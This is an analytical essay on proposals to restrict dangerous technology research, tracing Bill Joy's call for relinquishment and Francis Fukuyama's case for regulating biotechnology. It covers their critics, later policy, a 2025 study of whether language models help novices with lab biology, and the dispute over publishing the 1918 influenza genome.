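# Calls to regulate dangerous technology research, from Bill Joy and Francis Fukuyama to 2026, and the limits of regulation

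## Who Joy and Fukuyama were and what they feared

Some scientific research could do great harm if its products escaped from a laboratory or someone misused its results. Since the first atomic bombs, scientists, officials and critics have argued over whether to forbid such research, slow it, license it, or leave it to researchers' judgement. By 2000 the argument had spread from nuclear physics to biology and computing. That year the American computer scientist Bill Joy made one of the best-known proposals, that people give up some lines of research altogether. In 2002 the American political theorist Francis Fukuyama made another, that states regulate biotechnology as a middle course between leaving it free and banning large parts of it.

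### A warning from Sun Microsystems

Joy, born in Michigan in 1954, built much of the technology he later worried about. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he led the design of a version of the Unix operating system. According to the Computer History Museum, it was the first version with the internet's communication rules built in. In 1982 he co-founded Sun Microsystems, a maker of workstations and servers, where he helped create the Java programming language. He became the company's chief scientist in 1998, as Dixon noted in the newspaper profile *Our Technological Future* (2000).

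That autumn he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference and heard him argue that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to that conversation. He had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, who had a record of good predictions, expected them in the near term. Kurzweil's next book troubled him more. It quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", about a society that hands over its decisions to machines, one sensible step at a time, until it depends on them too much to switch them off. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but still saw some merit in the passage.

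Joy's essay appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. The magazine was an odd place for a warning because it had spent most of a decade promoting digital technology and scorning anyone who wanted to restrain it, as Brown and Duguid recalled in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a reply to Joy. Its readers were not ready for his message. The essay made Joy a public figure on the subject. He gave at least one talk a week in the following months, and some people compared the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Brown and Duguid thought Einstein's letter was much more measured. Joy left Sun in 2003 and later became a venture capitalist with an interest in green technology.

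### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Genetic engineering was the most advanced of the three technologies in Joy's essay. It is the deliberate alteration of the genes of living things. By 2000 the US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 engineered crops, and more than half of the world's soybeans carried genes from other forms of life. Joy expected the field to yield treatments for most diseases, but he feared that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might release a plague. He took the image from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, maddened by the murder of his family, makes a contagious disease that kills selectively.

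Joy used the word "nanotechnology" as the engineer Eric Drexler had in the 1980s, to mean building things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines called "assemblers". Assemblers might make almost anything cheaply, including more assemblers. Drexler had warned that hardy artificial "bacteria" could crowd out the real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days, a prospect enthusiasts nicknamed "gray goo". Joy had set the idea of assemblers aside after physicists persuaded him that it might not work. He returned to it in the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and he then thought assemblers likely within twenty years. Those twenty years have passed without one, and this now looks like the weakest of his three fears.

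Joy used "robotics" to cover machine intelligence as well as machines with bodies. He expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that an intelligent robot might then be possible. He thought it would be only a small step from there to a robot species that could make improved copies of itself. To show what might follow, he quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew a comparison with what happened after the isthmus of Panama joined the two Americas. Placental mammals from the north took only a few thousand years to wipe out almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec reasoned that in a free market, superior robots would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. This could happen without the robots being hostile to people. In March 2000 the technology news site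 The Register, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, found the essay well worth reading but doubted that a robotic world would come in its readers' lifetimes, if at all.

### Why copying mattered

Joy was most alarmed that the products of all three technologies could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a germ or a replicating machine can keep multiplying after a single release. If every copy makes one more copy in each round, a single specimen becomes more than a billion after thirty rounds. Joy knew this pattern from computer networks, where a runaway program can at worst disable machines or bring down a service, whereas an engineered organism would harm people and crops.

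Self-replication also reduced what an attacker would need. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought that with the new technologies, knowledge alone might be enough. He called this prospect knowledge-enabled mass destruction and based his proposal to give up research on it.

Brown and Duguid did not think self-replicating technologies could take over as easily as Joy feared, because anything that replicates depends on its material surroundings, which limit its growth. They also accused Joy of tunnel vision, of predicting the future from the technology alone and ignoring the society around it. Their best example was genetically engineered food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years, European regulators, Indian protesters and wary shoppers had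 thrown the industry into confusion. The example is good evidence against the claim that society can never stop a technology. It is weaker against Joy's particular fear, because someone who wants to start an epidemic doesn't need customers, as a seed company does.

### Fukuyama's worry about human nature

Fukuyama, born in Chicago in 1952, came to the subject from political philosophy. *Francis Fukuyama, PhD*, from the President's Council on Bioethics, lists a degree in classics, a doctorate in political science, years at the RAND Corporation (a policy research institute) and service on the State Department's planning staff. He was a little-known official there in 1989 when he published "The End of History?", the article that made him famous. It argued that liberal democracy and the market economy no longer had a serious rival. Ten years later, according to *natural right and biotechnology*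 in the Claremont Review of Books, he conceded that he had no answer to one objection, that history cannot end while science goes on, because science may change the human beings whom political systems are built to suit.

Fukuyama gave his answer in *Our Posthuman Future*, published in the spring of 2002. That January, President George W. Bush had appointed him to the new President's Council on Bioethics, which also gave him an official role in the debate. UPI (2002) reported that the 18-member council would advise on embryo research, cloning, assisted reproduction and the uses of genetics and brain science.

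Presenting *Our Posthuman Future* to the Carnegie Council, a forum on ethics in international affairs, Fukuyama (2002) argued that the utopian revolutions of the past two centuries had failed because they had a false picture of human beings. Communism, for instance, asked people to care for all humanity as they care for their families, and they would not. It tried to change them with labour camps and doubtful theories of behaviour, but these tools were crude, and biotechnology might supply ones that work.

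He saw several ways this might happen. Research might trace intelligence or a tendency to crime to particular genes, a finding few people would welcome. Drugs might reshape character, and he thought this had already begun with parents and schools giving Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, to boys who merely found it hard to sit still. People might live to 150 and refuse to make room for their great-grandchildren. Genetic engineering worried him most, because parents could use it to give their children advantages that later generations would inherit.

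This last fear rests on a claim about rights. Near the end of his life, Thomas Jefferson wrote that most people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama took this as a statement of fact on which political equality depends. If the rich could breed the boots and spurs into their children, it would no longer be true. An audience member replied that people already differ greatly in their gifts and the law treats them as equals anyway. Fukuyama answered that natural gifts do not follow ethnic lines and that they fade within families, so a tycoon's son is as likely as not to be a good-for-nothing. Genetic engineering could make such advantages permanent.

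The reviewer for Prospect disagreed, arguing that equal dignity is a valuable fiction and had never been an empirical fact, that people keep it up because it protects them, and that a society could keep it up even if its members differed more than they do now. Much of Fukuyama's case depends on this point. If equality is a convention, genetic enhancement makes it harder to defend but does not destroy its foundation. Fukuyama's remark about permanence still has some force, though, because a convention may also fail once one group can see, generation after generation, that it is stronger and cleverer than another.

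### Two fears and two remedies

Joy and Fukuyama are often discussed together. Within weeks of the publication of Fukuyama's book, *Intellectual expresses skepticism about our posthuman future*, a post at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, placed him in a line of thinking that already included Joy. The journalist Joel Garreau interviewed both men for *Radical Evolution*, his book on human enhancement. The pairing makes sense because both thought that a technology with great benefits could end in disaster, though they feared different disasters.

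Joy feared that very many people would die. Fukuyama feared a future like that of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel in which everyone is healthy and content but, on his reading, no longer fully human. In the opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, excerpted by Macmillan, Fukuyama mentions Joy by name and argues that threats like the ones Joy described are the easiest to deal with because they are obvious, and people who expect a machine to kill them will take precautions. He cited nuclear weapons, which governments had controlled strictly from 1945. Joy drew the opposite lesson from the same history, because an arms race followed even though everyone could see what the bomb did.

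Each man mentioned the other's main concern in passing. Joy wrote that splitting humanity into unequal species would threaten democracy, and Fukuyama acknowledged that biotechnology might produce new viruses and "superbugs". Their main fears differed, and so did their remedies. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of some knowledge, while Fukuyama thought it neither possible nor desirable to stop knowledge from accumulating and wanted a public agency to steer its uses.

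### Forms of control

Regulation means binding rules that a public authority sets and backs with penalties. The strictest kind is an outright ban. Fukuyama wanted one on reproductive cloning, the making of cloned children. But he thought an outright ban was wrong for most other biotechnologies, according to *A Posthuman Future?*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article he published in early 2002.

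Britain allows research on embryos under licences from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which sets the terms and can enforce them. Fukuyama favoured an American ban on cloning embryos, even for research, but he told an audience at the Carnegie Council that he could live with the British arrangement.

A moratorium is a temporary halt, which researchers may agree on among themselves or a government may impose. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) keeps one in force for some gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent a new or stronger property. Potentially dangerous work of this kind that is federally funded must wait until the funding agencies have issued guidance and set up a review system.

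The same policy also relies on a condition on funding, so it binds only those who take federal money. No federal agency may pay for gain-of-function research that meets the policy's definition of "dangerous", and a researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funds for up to five years. The government can do little more than encourage laboratories without federal money to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

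A voluntary code is a set of rules that people choose to follow and the state does not enforce. Joy hoped that scientists and engineers would take an oath like the one doctors take, and would report colleagues who broke it, even if they themselves suffered greatly for doing so.

These controls are hardest to apply to dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Thomas Douglas (2014) says the ethical problem arises when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether doing the research is permissible.

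Scientific recklessness means exposing others, without adequate justification, to a grave risk that the researcher knows or should know about. This definition is broader than the one in Heather Douglas's *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), which follows legal usage in calling people reckless if they know of an unreasonable risk and negligent if they should have known of it but didn't.

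Dangerous research may be hard to regulate because it is fast, spread out and useful. Joy expected the dangerous fields to advance as fast as computing had, and he thought small groups could take them up. Fukuyama admitted that a laboratory facing strict rules at home can move its research to another country. A government would also be reluctant to give up the work, because the techniques that might produce a plague might also cure diabetes.

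## Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy arrived at relinquishment by elimination. He looked at several ways of living with the new technologies, rejected them, and concluded that people should leave some of the technologies undeveloped and some of the knowledge behind them unsought. His essay mixes this argument with memories of his childhood and career, so a reader has to piece the steps together. They come to roughly this:

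1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics will produce things that can copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread out of control.
2. Knowledge alone will be enough to misuse them, which puts mass killing within reach of small groups and individuals.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, and no natural boundary separates their commercial uses from their military ones.
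4. Defensive shields would come too late, or would be at least as dangerous as the threat.
5. The only realistic course left is to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

The fifth statement doesn't quite follow from the first four. It also requires that enough people would respect the limit, and that avoiding the disaster would be worth more than the benefits they gave up. Joy spent much less of the essay on these two assumptions than on the dangers, and his critics challenged both.

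Joy also thought time was short, because of what he had read about the atomic bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos started work for fear that Hitler might get the bomb first. They carried on after Germany surrendered, and went ahead with the first test although some had worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy attributed this to momentum, and expected profit to give the new technologies similar momentum. He thought there might be less warning this time, because the last step to uncontrolled self-replication could be small and sudden.

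### How far a copy could spread

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. He described the debate two years later in The New York Review of Books, while reviewing *Prey*, a Michael Crichton novel in which swarms of microscopic robots chase people through the open air. Dyson pointed out that the chase was physically impossible, because air drag slows smaller flyers more, and a robot the size of a red blood cell could fly at most a tenth of an inch per second. He still took the novel's wider warning seriously, and thought biotechnology was as dangerous in the twenty-first century as nuclear technology had been in the twentieth.

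Brown and Duguid compared Joy with the economist Thomas Malthus, who reasoned that population grows exponentially while the food supply grows only linearly. By their account, his figures implied 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Malthus had projected a growth rate forward without considering what might change it, and they thought Joy had done the same. They also held that replicators depend on their surroundings. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs to spread. Human hosts can also organise against it, unlike the native seaweeds of the Mediterranean, which an invading species crowded out.

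These are good reasons to doubt that a replicator would kill everyone, but Joy's argument doesn't depend on that. An epidemic could run into all of these limits and still kill tens of millions of people before burning out, which would be reason enough to consider restraint. Brown and Duguid accepted that the new technologies might do great damage, and denied only that the damage would easily grow into the end of society.

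They were less cautious about machine intelligence. In 2001 they wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the learning ability, language or common sense of a five-year-old. Conversational AI has since made that judgement outdated, at least on language, so this part of their reply is less reassuring than it once was.

### Information and skill

Joy's argument depends most on his claim that knowledge alone is enough to use the new technologies. Governments can guard uranium, but he pointed out that ideas need no mining or refining and that anyone can copy them. He spoke at Harvard in May 2000, the day after the "I Love You" computer virus struck machines around the world. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that someone might soon distribute a self-propagating bomb just as easily. If more than knowledge is needed, states could control the technologies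 through materials and facilities, and would have less reason to restrict knowledge.

A trial in the summer of 2025 came close to testing this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help beginners do laboratory work that someone could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with safety filters switched off.

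Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants were told what to achieve but not how, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their only training was safety instruction and a four-hour course on using AI. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

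Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Because so few people succeeded, the comparison is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with AI access cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The help might therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

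Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The models did worse on a task that required particular DNA sequences and reagents, and often got both wrong. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

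For Joy's premise, the low success rate in both groups matters more than the difference between them. All 153 people could search the internet and use a working laboratory, but about 94% did not finish the core tasks, partly because they lacked bench skills that people learn through practice. Joy uses "knowledge" in two senses. The first is information, which spreads as freely as he feared but was not enough for most of these beginners. The second includes practised skill and might well be enough, but people cannot copy it as easily as a file.

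The trial only partly answers Joy, though. Nine people who started with almost no experience did finish, and an attack would not require the average beginner to succeed. Joy also had trained people in mind. He remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. A trial of novices has little bearing on someone who already knows the work, or on a well-funded group that can hire such people. But the trial was also easier than an attacker's task would be. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explained that the laboratory already held all the necessary equipment, so the trial measured know-how and not the difficulty of obtaining supplies.

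The trial also can't show what newer models would do. Its participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. A later model that supplied correct sequences might remove one obstacle, or poor manual skill might still stop people at the next step. High scores on written tests don't establish whether a model would help beginners. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet the beginners who could consult models of that generation gained no clear advantage overall.

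By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with AI did better than those with the internet alone, and on several tests they did better than trained experts. So far, AI seems to have narrowed the gap between novices and experts much more in information than in practical skill.

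A large gain in skill might not increase the danger by as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is only a judgement, but it suggests that they saw bench skill as one obstacle among several.

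### Commerce and the missing boundary

Joy thought commerce had made the old methods of arms control inadequate. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories and could separate military from civilian work reasonably well. Monitors could detect a test and measure its radioactivity. But companies were developing the new technologies for enormous markets, so Joy could not imagine confining the work to national laboratories.

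Kurzweil agreed, but used the point to argue against Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) described nanotechnology as the result of a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of technology. Many separate projects were pursuing this for their own purposes, so there was no central programme to close. He quoted Kaczynski's argument that people cannot discard the bad parts of modern technology and keep the good ones, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computing. Kurzweil agreed that the good and bad parts were entangled, but thought Kaczynski was wrong about whether the benefits or the harms were greater. He also argued that, in a competitive economy, giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for a person, a company or a nation.

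As commerce spreads a technology and makes its uses harder to separate, Joy's case that existing controls will fail gets stronger, but his own remedy of giving up some research gets harder to carry out. He recognized this difficulty and proposed a plan for inspections, but he did not explain how a society so dependent on markets for these technologies would come to accept that plan.

Brown and Duguid thought that technology and society shape each other, and that commerce gave society more control than Joy allowed. In 1974, nuclear experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but technical trouble, cost, protest and regulation helped keep the number to about 100. Large losses also make companies cautious without a ban on research. StarLink, a genetically engineered maize, earned its maker Aventis less than a million dollars in licences, then cost the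 firm hundreds of millions when it contaminated other crops.

Brown and Duguid also defended institutions for their slowness, which enthusiasts dislike. Universities, agencies, courts and professional bodies delay things, and delay is useful when speed is part of the danger. Brown and Duguid wanted new institutions where existing ones were too weak. They recalled that Americans in the early twentieth century had responded to industrial upheaval with antitrust laws and many civic associations. They hoped Joy's warning would help prompt society to prevent what he predicted.

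That hope makes Joy's essay useful even if its forecast was wrong. But the StarLink losses came only after the maize had entered the food supply, and a company can survive an expensive recall. If the first mistake could start an epidemic, society's controls would have to work before the product left the laboratory. Brown and Duguid thought they often would, because laboratories watch one another and agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health oversee risky work. Their argument is much less reassuring about a person working outside that network of laboratories and agencies.

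### Defences that might make matters worse

Before turning to relinquishment, Joy considered two ways of living with the danger. One was to spread into space, as some enthusiasts were already proposing. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and doubted that the travellers would escape their problems. The other was to build shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the living world, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the living world itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body.

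Joy said very little about defences against engineered disease and intelligent machines. He simply asserted that the technologies were too powerful to shield against in the time available, and that the side effects of trying would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. This is the least developed part of the essay. Societies have many defences against disease that are nothing like Drexler's machines. Brown and Duguid mentioned hand washing, sanitary codes and the reporting of infections, all of which have limited the spread of germs without any risk of getting out of control.

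Kurzweil's example was the computer virus. When the first viruses appeared, people feared that more sophisticated versions would destroy computer networks. Programmers and users built up defences instead, and he estimated the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and their connections. He knew that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this strengthened his case. He argued that because they are not deadly, people release them more readily and others respond in a more relaxed way. He expected a far more intense response to a lethal replicator.

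The comparison is weak because an intense response cannot always make up for lost time. A programmer can study a computer virus, send out a repair and restore a damaged machine from a backup, but nobody can bring a dead patient back to life. People can tolerate frequent small failures in computer security, and have improved it partly by learning from them. Joy worried about failures too large to accept as a way of learning.

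The Extropy Institute, which promoted the technological enhancement of human beings, replied to Joy with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling for faster research in open societies. It argued that less careful developers elsewhere would go ahead anyway, so only people with the most advanced knowledge could defend themselves. This argument depends on whether new knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, which may differ from one discovery to the next. Both Joy and the institute wrote as though the answer were the same for whole fields.

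### What people would give up, and who would obey

Joy's conclusion drew the angriest replies. Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might one day misuse the technology. He expected the answer to be no, and for so broad a ban it is. It is less clear that Joy wanted such a ban. He wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge", and thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he named three enormous fields as the source of the danger and never listed which research within them should stop, which left him open to the charge of wanting a broad ban.

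Kurzweil said that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He shared Joy's fears and often defended him against people who thought the dangers impossible, but he opposed giving up a whole field. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would forgo only particular designs. The Foresight Institute had drafted a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal would ban replicating machines that carry their own instructions. Each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central computer, whose operators could prevent unwanted copying.

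These rules are much more practical than a ban on nanotechnology, since a researcher can know whether a design breaks them. Unfortunately, they suit a kind of nanotechnology that did not arrive. Kurzweil acknowledged that the central-computer design is impossible in biology, because living things carry their own instructions. A fine-grained rule for biology would have to specify particular experiments or results. Joy's wording allows such a rule, so he and Kurzweil disagreed less on this point than the titles of their essays suggest.

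Kurzweil also objected that a broad ban would drive work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave deadly expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. The Extropy Institute called this disarming the responsible. It saw practically no chance of worldwide agreement, because six billion people would not give up technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and weapons.

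The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Joy explained that creating such weapons took enormous effort, but rogue nations and terrorists could easily duplicate them once they existed. The country was therefore safer if it did not do the work, even if no one else promised to stop. If discovery is hard and copying is easy, the most capable laboratories are an important source of the danger, and their restraint keeps some weapons from people who could never have invented them.

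This is the best version of Joy's case, but it is narrower than the one in his essay. It applies only to discoveries that nobody has yet made and that few laboratories could make. Giving up the research would not hinder a group that could do the original work in secret. The argument also does not support abandoning an entire field that thousands of laboratories are already exploring.

The Extropy Institute compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief demands little and might bring an infinite reward. It thought Joy's conclusion was likewise guaranteed, because he weighed the risk of extinction against small losses and left out the people who would keep dying of diseases that the technologies might cure.

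The comparison is only partly fair, because Joy cited a large risk rather than a tiny chance of an infinite loss. He relied on the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. If the risk were that large and relinquishment would remove much of it, considerable sacrifices would make sense. But Leslie's figure was a judgement about extinction in general, and Joy didn't estimate how far relinquishment would reduce the risk.

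Dyson objected in defence of freedom, saying that Joy was advocating censorship of scientific inquiry. The organisers of the Davos debate had asked him to take an extreme libertarian position against Joy's extreme precaution. He defined precaution as the view that any action carrying a risk of major disaster must stop, whatever is lost by stopping. His own side would weigh risks against benefits and count the loss of liberty as a harm.

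Dyson took his argument from *Areopagitica*, the speech in which the poet John Milton asked the English Parliament in 1644 to let people print books without a licence. Milton accepted that books could be dangerous, and compared them to the dragon's teeth of legend, which sprang up as armed men. He wanted the authorities to watch books closely and punish the bad ones "thereafter", once they had done harm, because a censor who removes the opportunity for vice removes the same amount of virtue. Dyson proposed replacing "book" with "experiment" in this argument. He thought the fear of an escaped germ was similar to Parliament's fear of an irreversible moral contagion, which arose when religious wars were killing people across Europe.

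The analogy is good on one point, since a licensing authority would have to judge research before anyone knew the results, and would surely stop some work that would have saved lives. It is much weaker on timing. A dangerous book harms people through readers, who can argue with it or put it down, and a court can punish the printer while the argument continues. A germ can infect people without persuading them of anything, and punishing a researcher after an epidemic has started does nothing for those already infected.

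Dyson also accepted some limits on research, provided that scientists chose them. In The New York Review of Books he praised biologists for halting gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on rules, which forbade the most dangerous experiments outright. He objected to an authority imposing such bans on scientists.

### Inspections, oaths and insurance

Joy knew that a promise to give up research would be worth little unless someone could check that it was kept. He thought verification would be difficult but possible, and wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but on a scale nobody had attempted. He said that checking becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Inspectors would have to examine companies as well as government laboratories, and monitor research on computer networks as well as in buildings.

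This would require people to give up some privacy and companies some of their secrets. Joy expected strong resistance and suggested new protections for intellectual property, so that a firm could open its work to inspectors without losing it to competitors. The biological weapons treaty, which was his model, had a discouraging record. Dyson thought the world was better off with the treaty, but he conceded that it might be impossible to verify and noted that the Soviet Union had broken it on a large scale.

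The critics' proposals would also have meant some loss of privacy. Kurzweil's programme included regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance, so he disagreed with Joy more about what to forbid than about whether monitoring was needed. Brown and Duguid worried that people who overestimate a threat may come to treat civil liberties as a luxury. They recalled that Malthus's mistaken calculations had helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain.

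The scientists' oath was part of this plan for checking compliance. An oath alone looks weak, because someone who wants to start an epidemic will not keep it, if he takes it at all. Brown and Duguid said that refusals by individual scientists seemed weak beside the threat Joy described. The duty to report colleagues, which Joy attached to the oath, could do more, because colleagues are present every day, unlike inspectors, and can recognise work that an outsider would miss. Joy cited the physicist Hans Bethe, a senior survivor of the bomb project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, a London group had already drafted a suitable oath for scientists, engineers and executives.

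In a Washington Post article that Dyson quoted, Joy listed five first steps and put relinquishment last. The first was the oath, which corporate leaders would take too. An international body would examine the dangers of new technology in public. Stricter liability would make companies answer for the consequences of their products and insure against them. International authorities would control knowledge and technologies that had great potential but were too dangerous to sell. Only the most dangerous work would be abandoned. This scheme is more moderate than the *Wired* essay suggests, because it includes several controls short of abandonment.

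Insurance is hard to reconcile with a footnote in Joy's own essay, which cites an argument by David Forrest, who wrote on regulating nanotechnology, that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere. A company strictly liable for such a loss should never begin the work. Liability may encourage companies to take care over accidents they could afford, but it cannot price the catastrophe that worried Joy most. Joy observed that Forrest's analysis left only government regulation, which he did not find comforting.

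### The genome of the 1918 influenza virus

Five years later, Joy and Kurzweil found a case they agreed on. In October 2005, American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. The US Department of Health and Human Services placed the virus's full genome in a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) records that Kurzweil first called for the data to be removed immediately. Just over a week later, he and Joy published an article together in The New York Times.

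Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They wrote that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb, and they thought the genome was more dangerous, partly because an attacker would need no rare materials. They also wrote that an atomic bomb in a modern city might kill up to a million people, while a highly contagious and deadly virus might kill tens of millions or more.

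Joy and Kurzweil wrote in the article that making the virus from its published sequence would be difficult but far from impossible, which is a milder form of Joy's claim about knowledge. Scientists had just rebuilt the virus, which showed that it was possible for experts. The 2025 trial gives some reason to stress the difficulty, at least for beginners working alone.

Supporters of publication argued that the genome could help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy thought most of that benefit was possible without publishing the full genome. Researchers could publish particular findings about why the virus was so deadly, and might share the complete sequence with other scientists under suitable security. Kurzweil and Joy also asked scientific organisations to agree on international limits to such publications. Joy had originally proposed restricting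 what people might try to find out. By 2005, at least in this case, he was arguing instead for restricting who could read the results, which was something close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

Joy had also changed his view of defence. In 2000 he had dismissed shields against genetic engineering as unachievable or too dangerous, and treated the Manhattan Project as a warning about momentum. Now he and Kurzweil called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses, natural or man-made. They had less hope of undoing the publication. The sequence had been public for more than a week, and they compared withdrawing it to gathering horses back into the barn.

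## Fukuyama's case for a regulator

Fukuyama answered Joy in *New Perspectives Quarterly*, and Molloy (2001) copied the exchange to a mailing list as *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment*. When the magazine asked whether relinquishment was viable, Fukuyama replied that renouncing science is extremely difficult once people are on the "technological escalator". He expected scientists to be the first obstacle. In his experience, they could not comprehend why society might want to slow technology down, because they had assumed since Francis Bacon's time that scientific progress benefits everyone.

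Fukuyama saw no reason to presume that more science is always best, and he thought Joy's arguments might help people to question that assumption seriously. This was a friendlier response than Joy got from Kurzweil or the Extropy Institute. Fukuyama doubted only that people would give up the research. As an alternative, he pointed to how governments had used diplomacy, institutions and deterrence to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and at least keep them in the hands of states. He attributed this to the "specific character" of nuclear weapons, which is an awkward qualification because Joy's complaint was that the new technologies had a different character.

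### Obvious dangers and subtle ones

In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama gave two reasons why nuclear weapons are easier to control than biotechnology. Building them is very expensive and takes large, visible institutions, so a private group is unlikely to try. They are also so plainly dangerous that governments quickly agreed on the need for controls. Biotechnology work can be done in smaller, cheaper laboratories, and people disagree about how much harm it might do.

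Fukuyama's remark that threats like Joy's are the easiest to deal with depends only on how obvious they are. He grouped new viruses with nuclear weapons because a man-made plague is as plain a danger as a bomb. But an obvious danger may still be hard to police if a small laboratory can produce it, which was what worried Joy. The book therefore supports only the narrower claim that governments can agree more easily about openly deadly technologies, but can control them more easily only if the work is also expensive and hard to hide.

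Fukuyama also argued that biotechnology is easier to police than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a few violations matter less. He reasoned that terrorists with a single bomb would endanger the whole world, whereas an Iraq that could clone Saddam Hussein would not be much of a threat. The comparison depends on his choice of cloning, because if Iraq had engineered a contagious germ instead, that one violation might have been as bad as the bomb.

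In the preface, Fukuyama explained that his book did not deal with biological weapons, though he thought bioterrorism strengthened the case for political control of science. *Gene Regime* (Fukuyama, 2002), an article drawn from the book, returned to the subject after someone posted anthrax to American addresses in the autumn of 2001. In it, he called a rogue researcher or laboratory producing dangerous agents a real threat that "needs somehow to be addressed", but he did not suggest how.

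### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Fukuyama thought that one of the greatest obstacles to regulation was the belief that it could not work. This belief pleased people who were enthusiastic about technology and discouraged those who were worried about it, and he feared that it would come true if enough people held it. He replied by listing things that people cannot freely develop or trade, including ballistic missiles, chemical weapons, replacement body parts and many drugs. Governments could exert some control even over the internet. For example, China had made Yahoo! and MSN restrict unsympathetic stories on their Chinese-language sites by threatening their right to operate there.

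Fukuyama conceded that people get around every system of regulation and that most technologies eventually get developed, but he didn't think this defeated the purpose of having laws. Every country punishes murder and murders still happen, but nobody takes this as a reason to make murder legal. In the same way, an American ban on reproductive cloning would still serve its purpose if a few Americans went abroad to have themselves cloned. At the Carnegie Council, Fukuyama compared such a ban to the one on incest. If another country let brothers and sisters marry, American law would still govern how people behaved in America.

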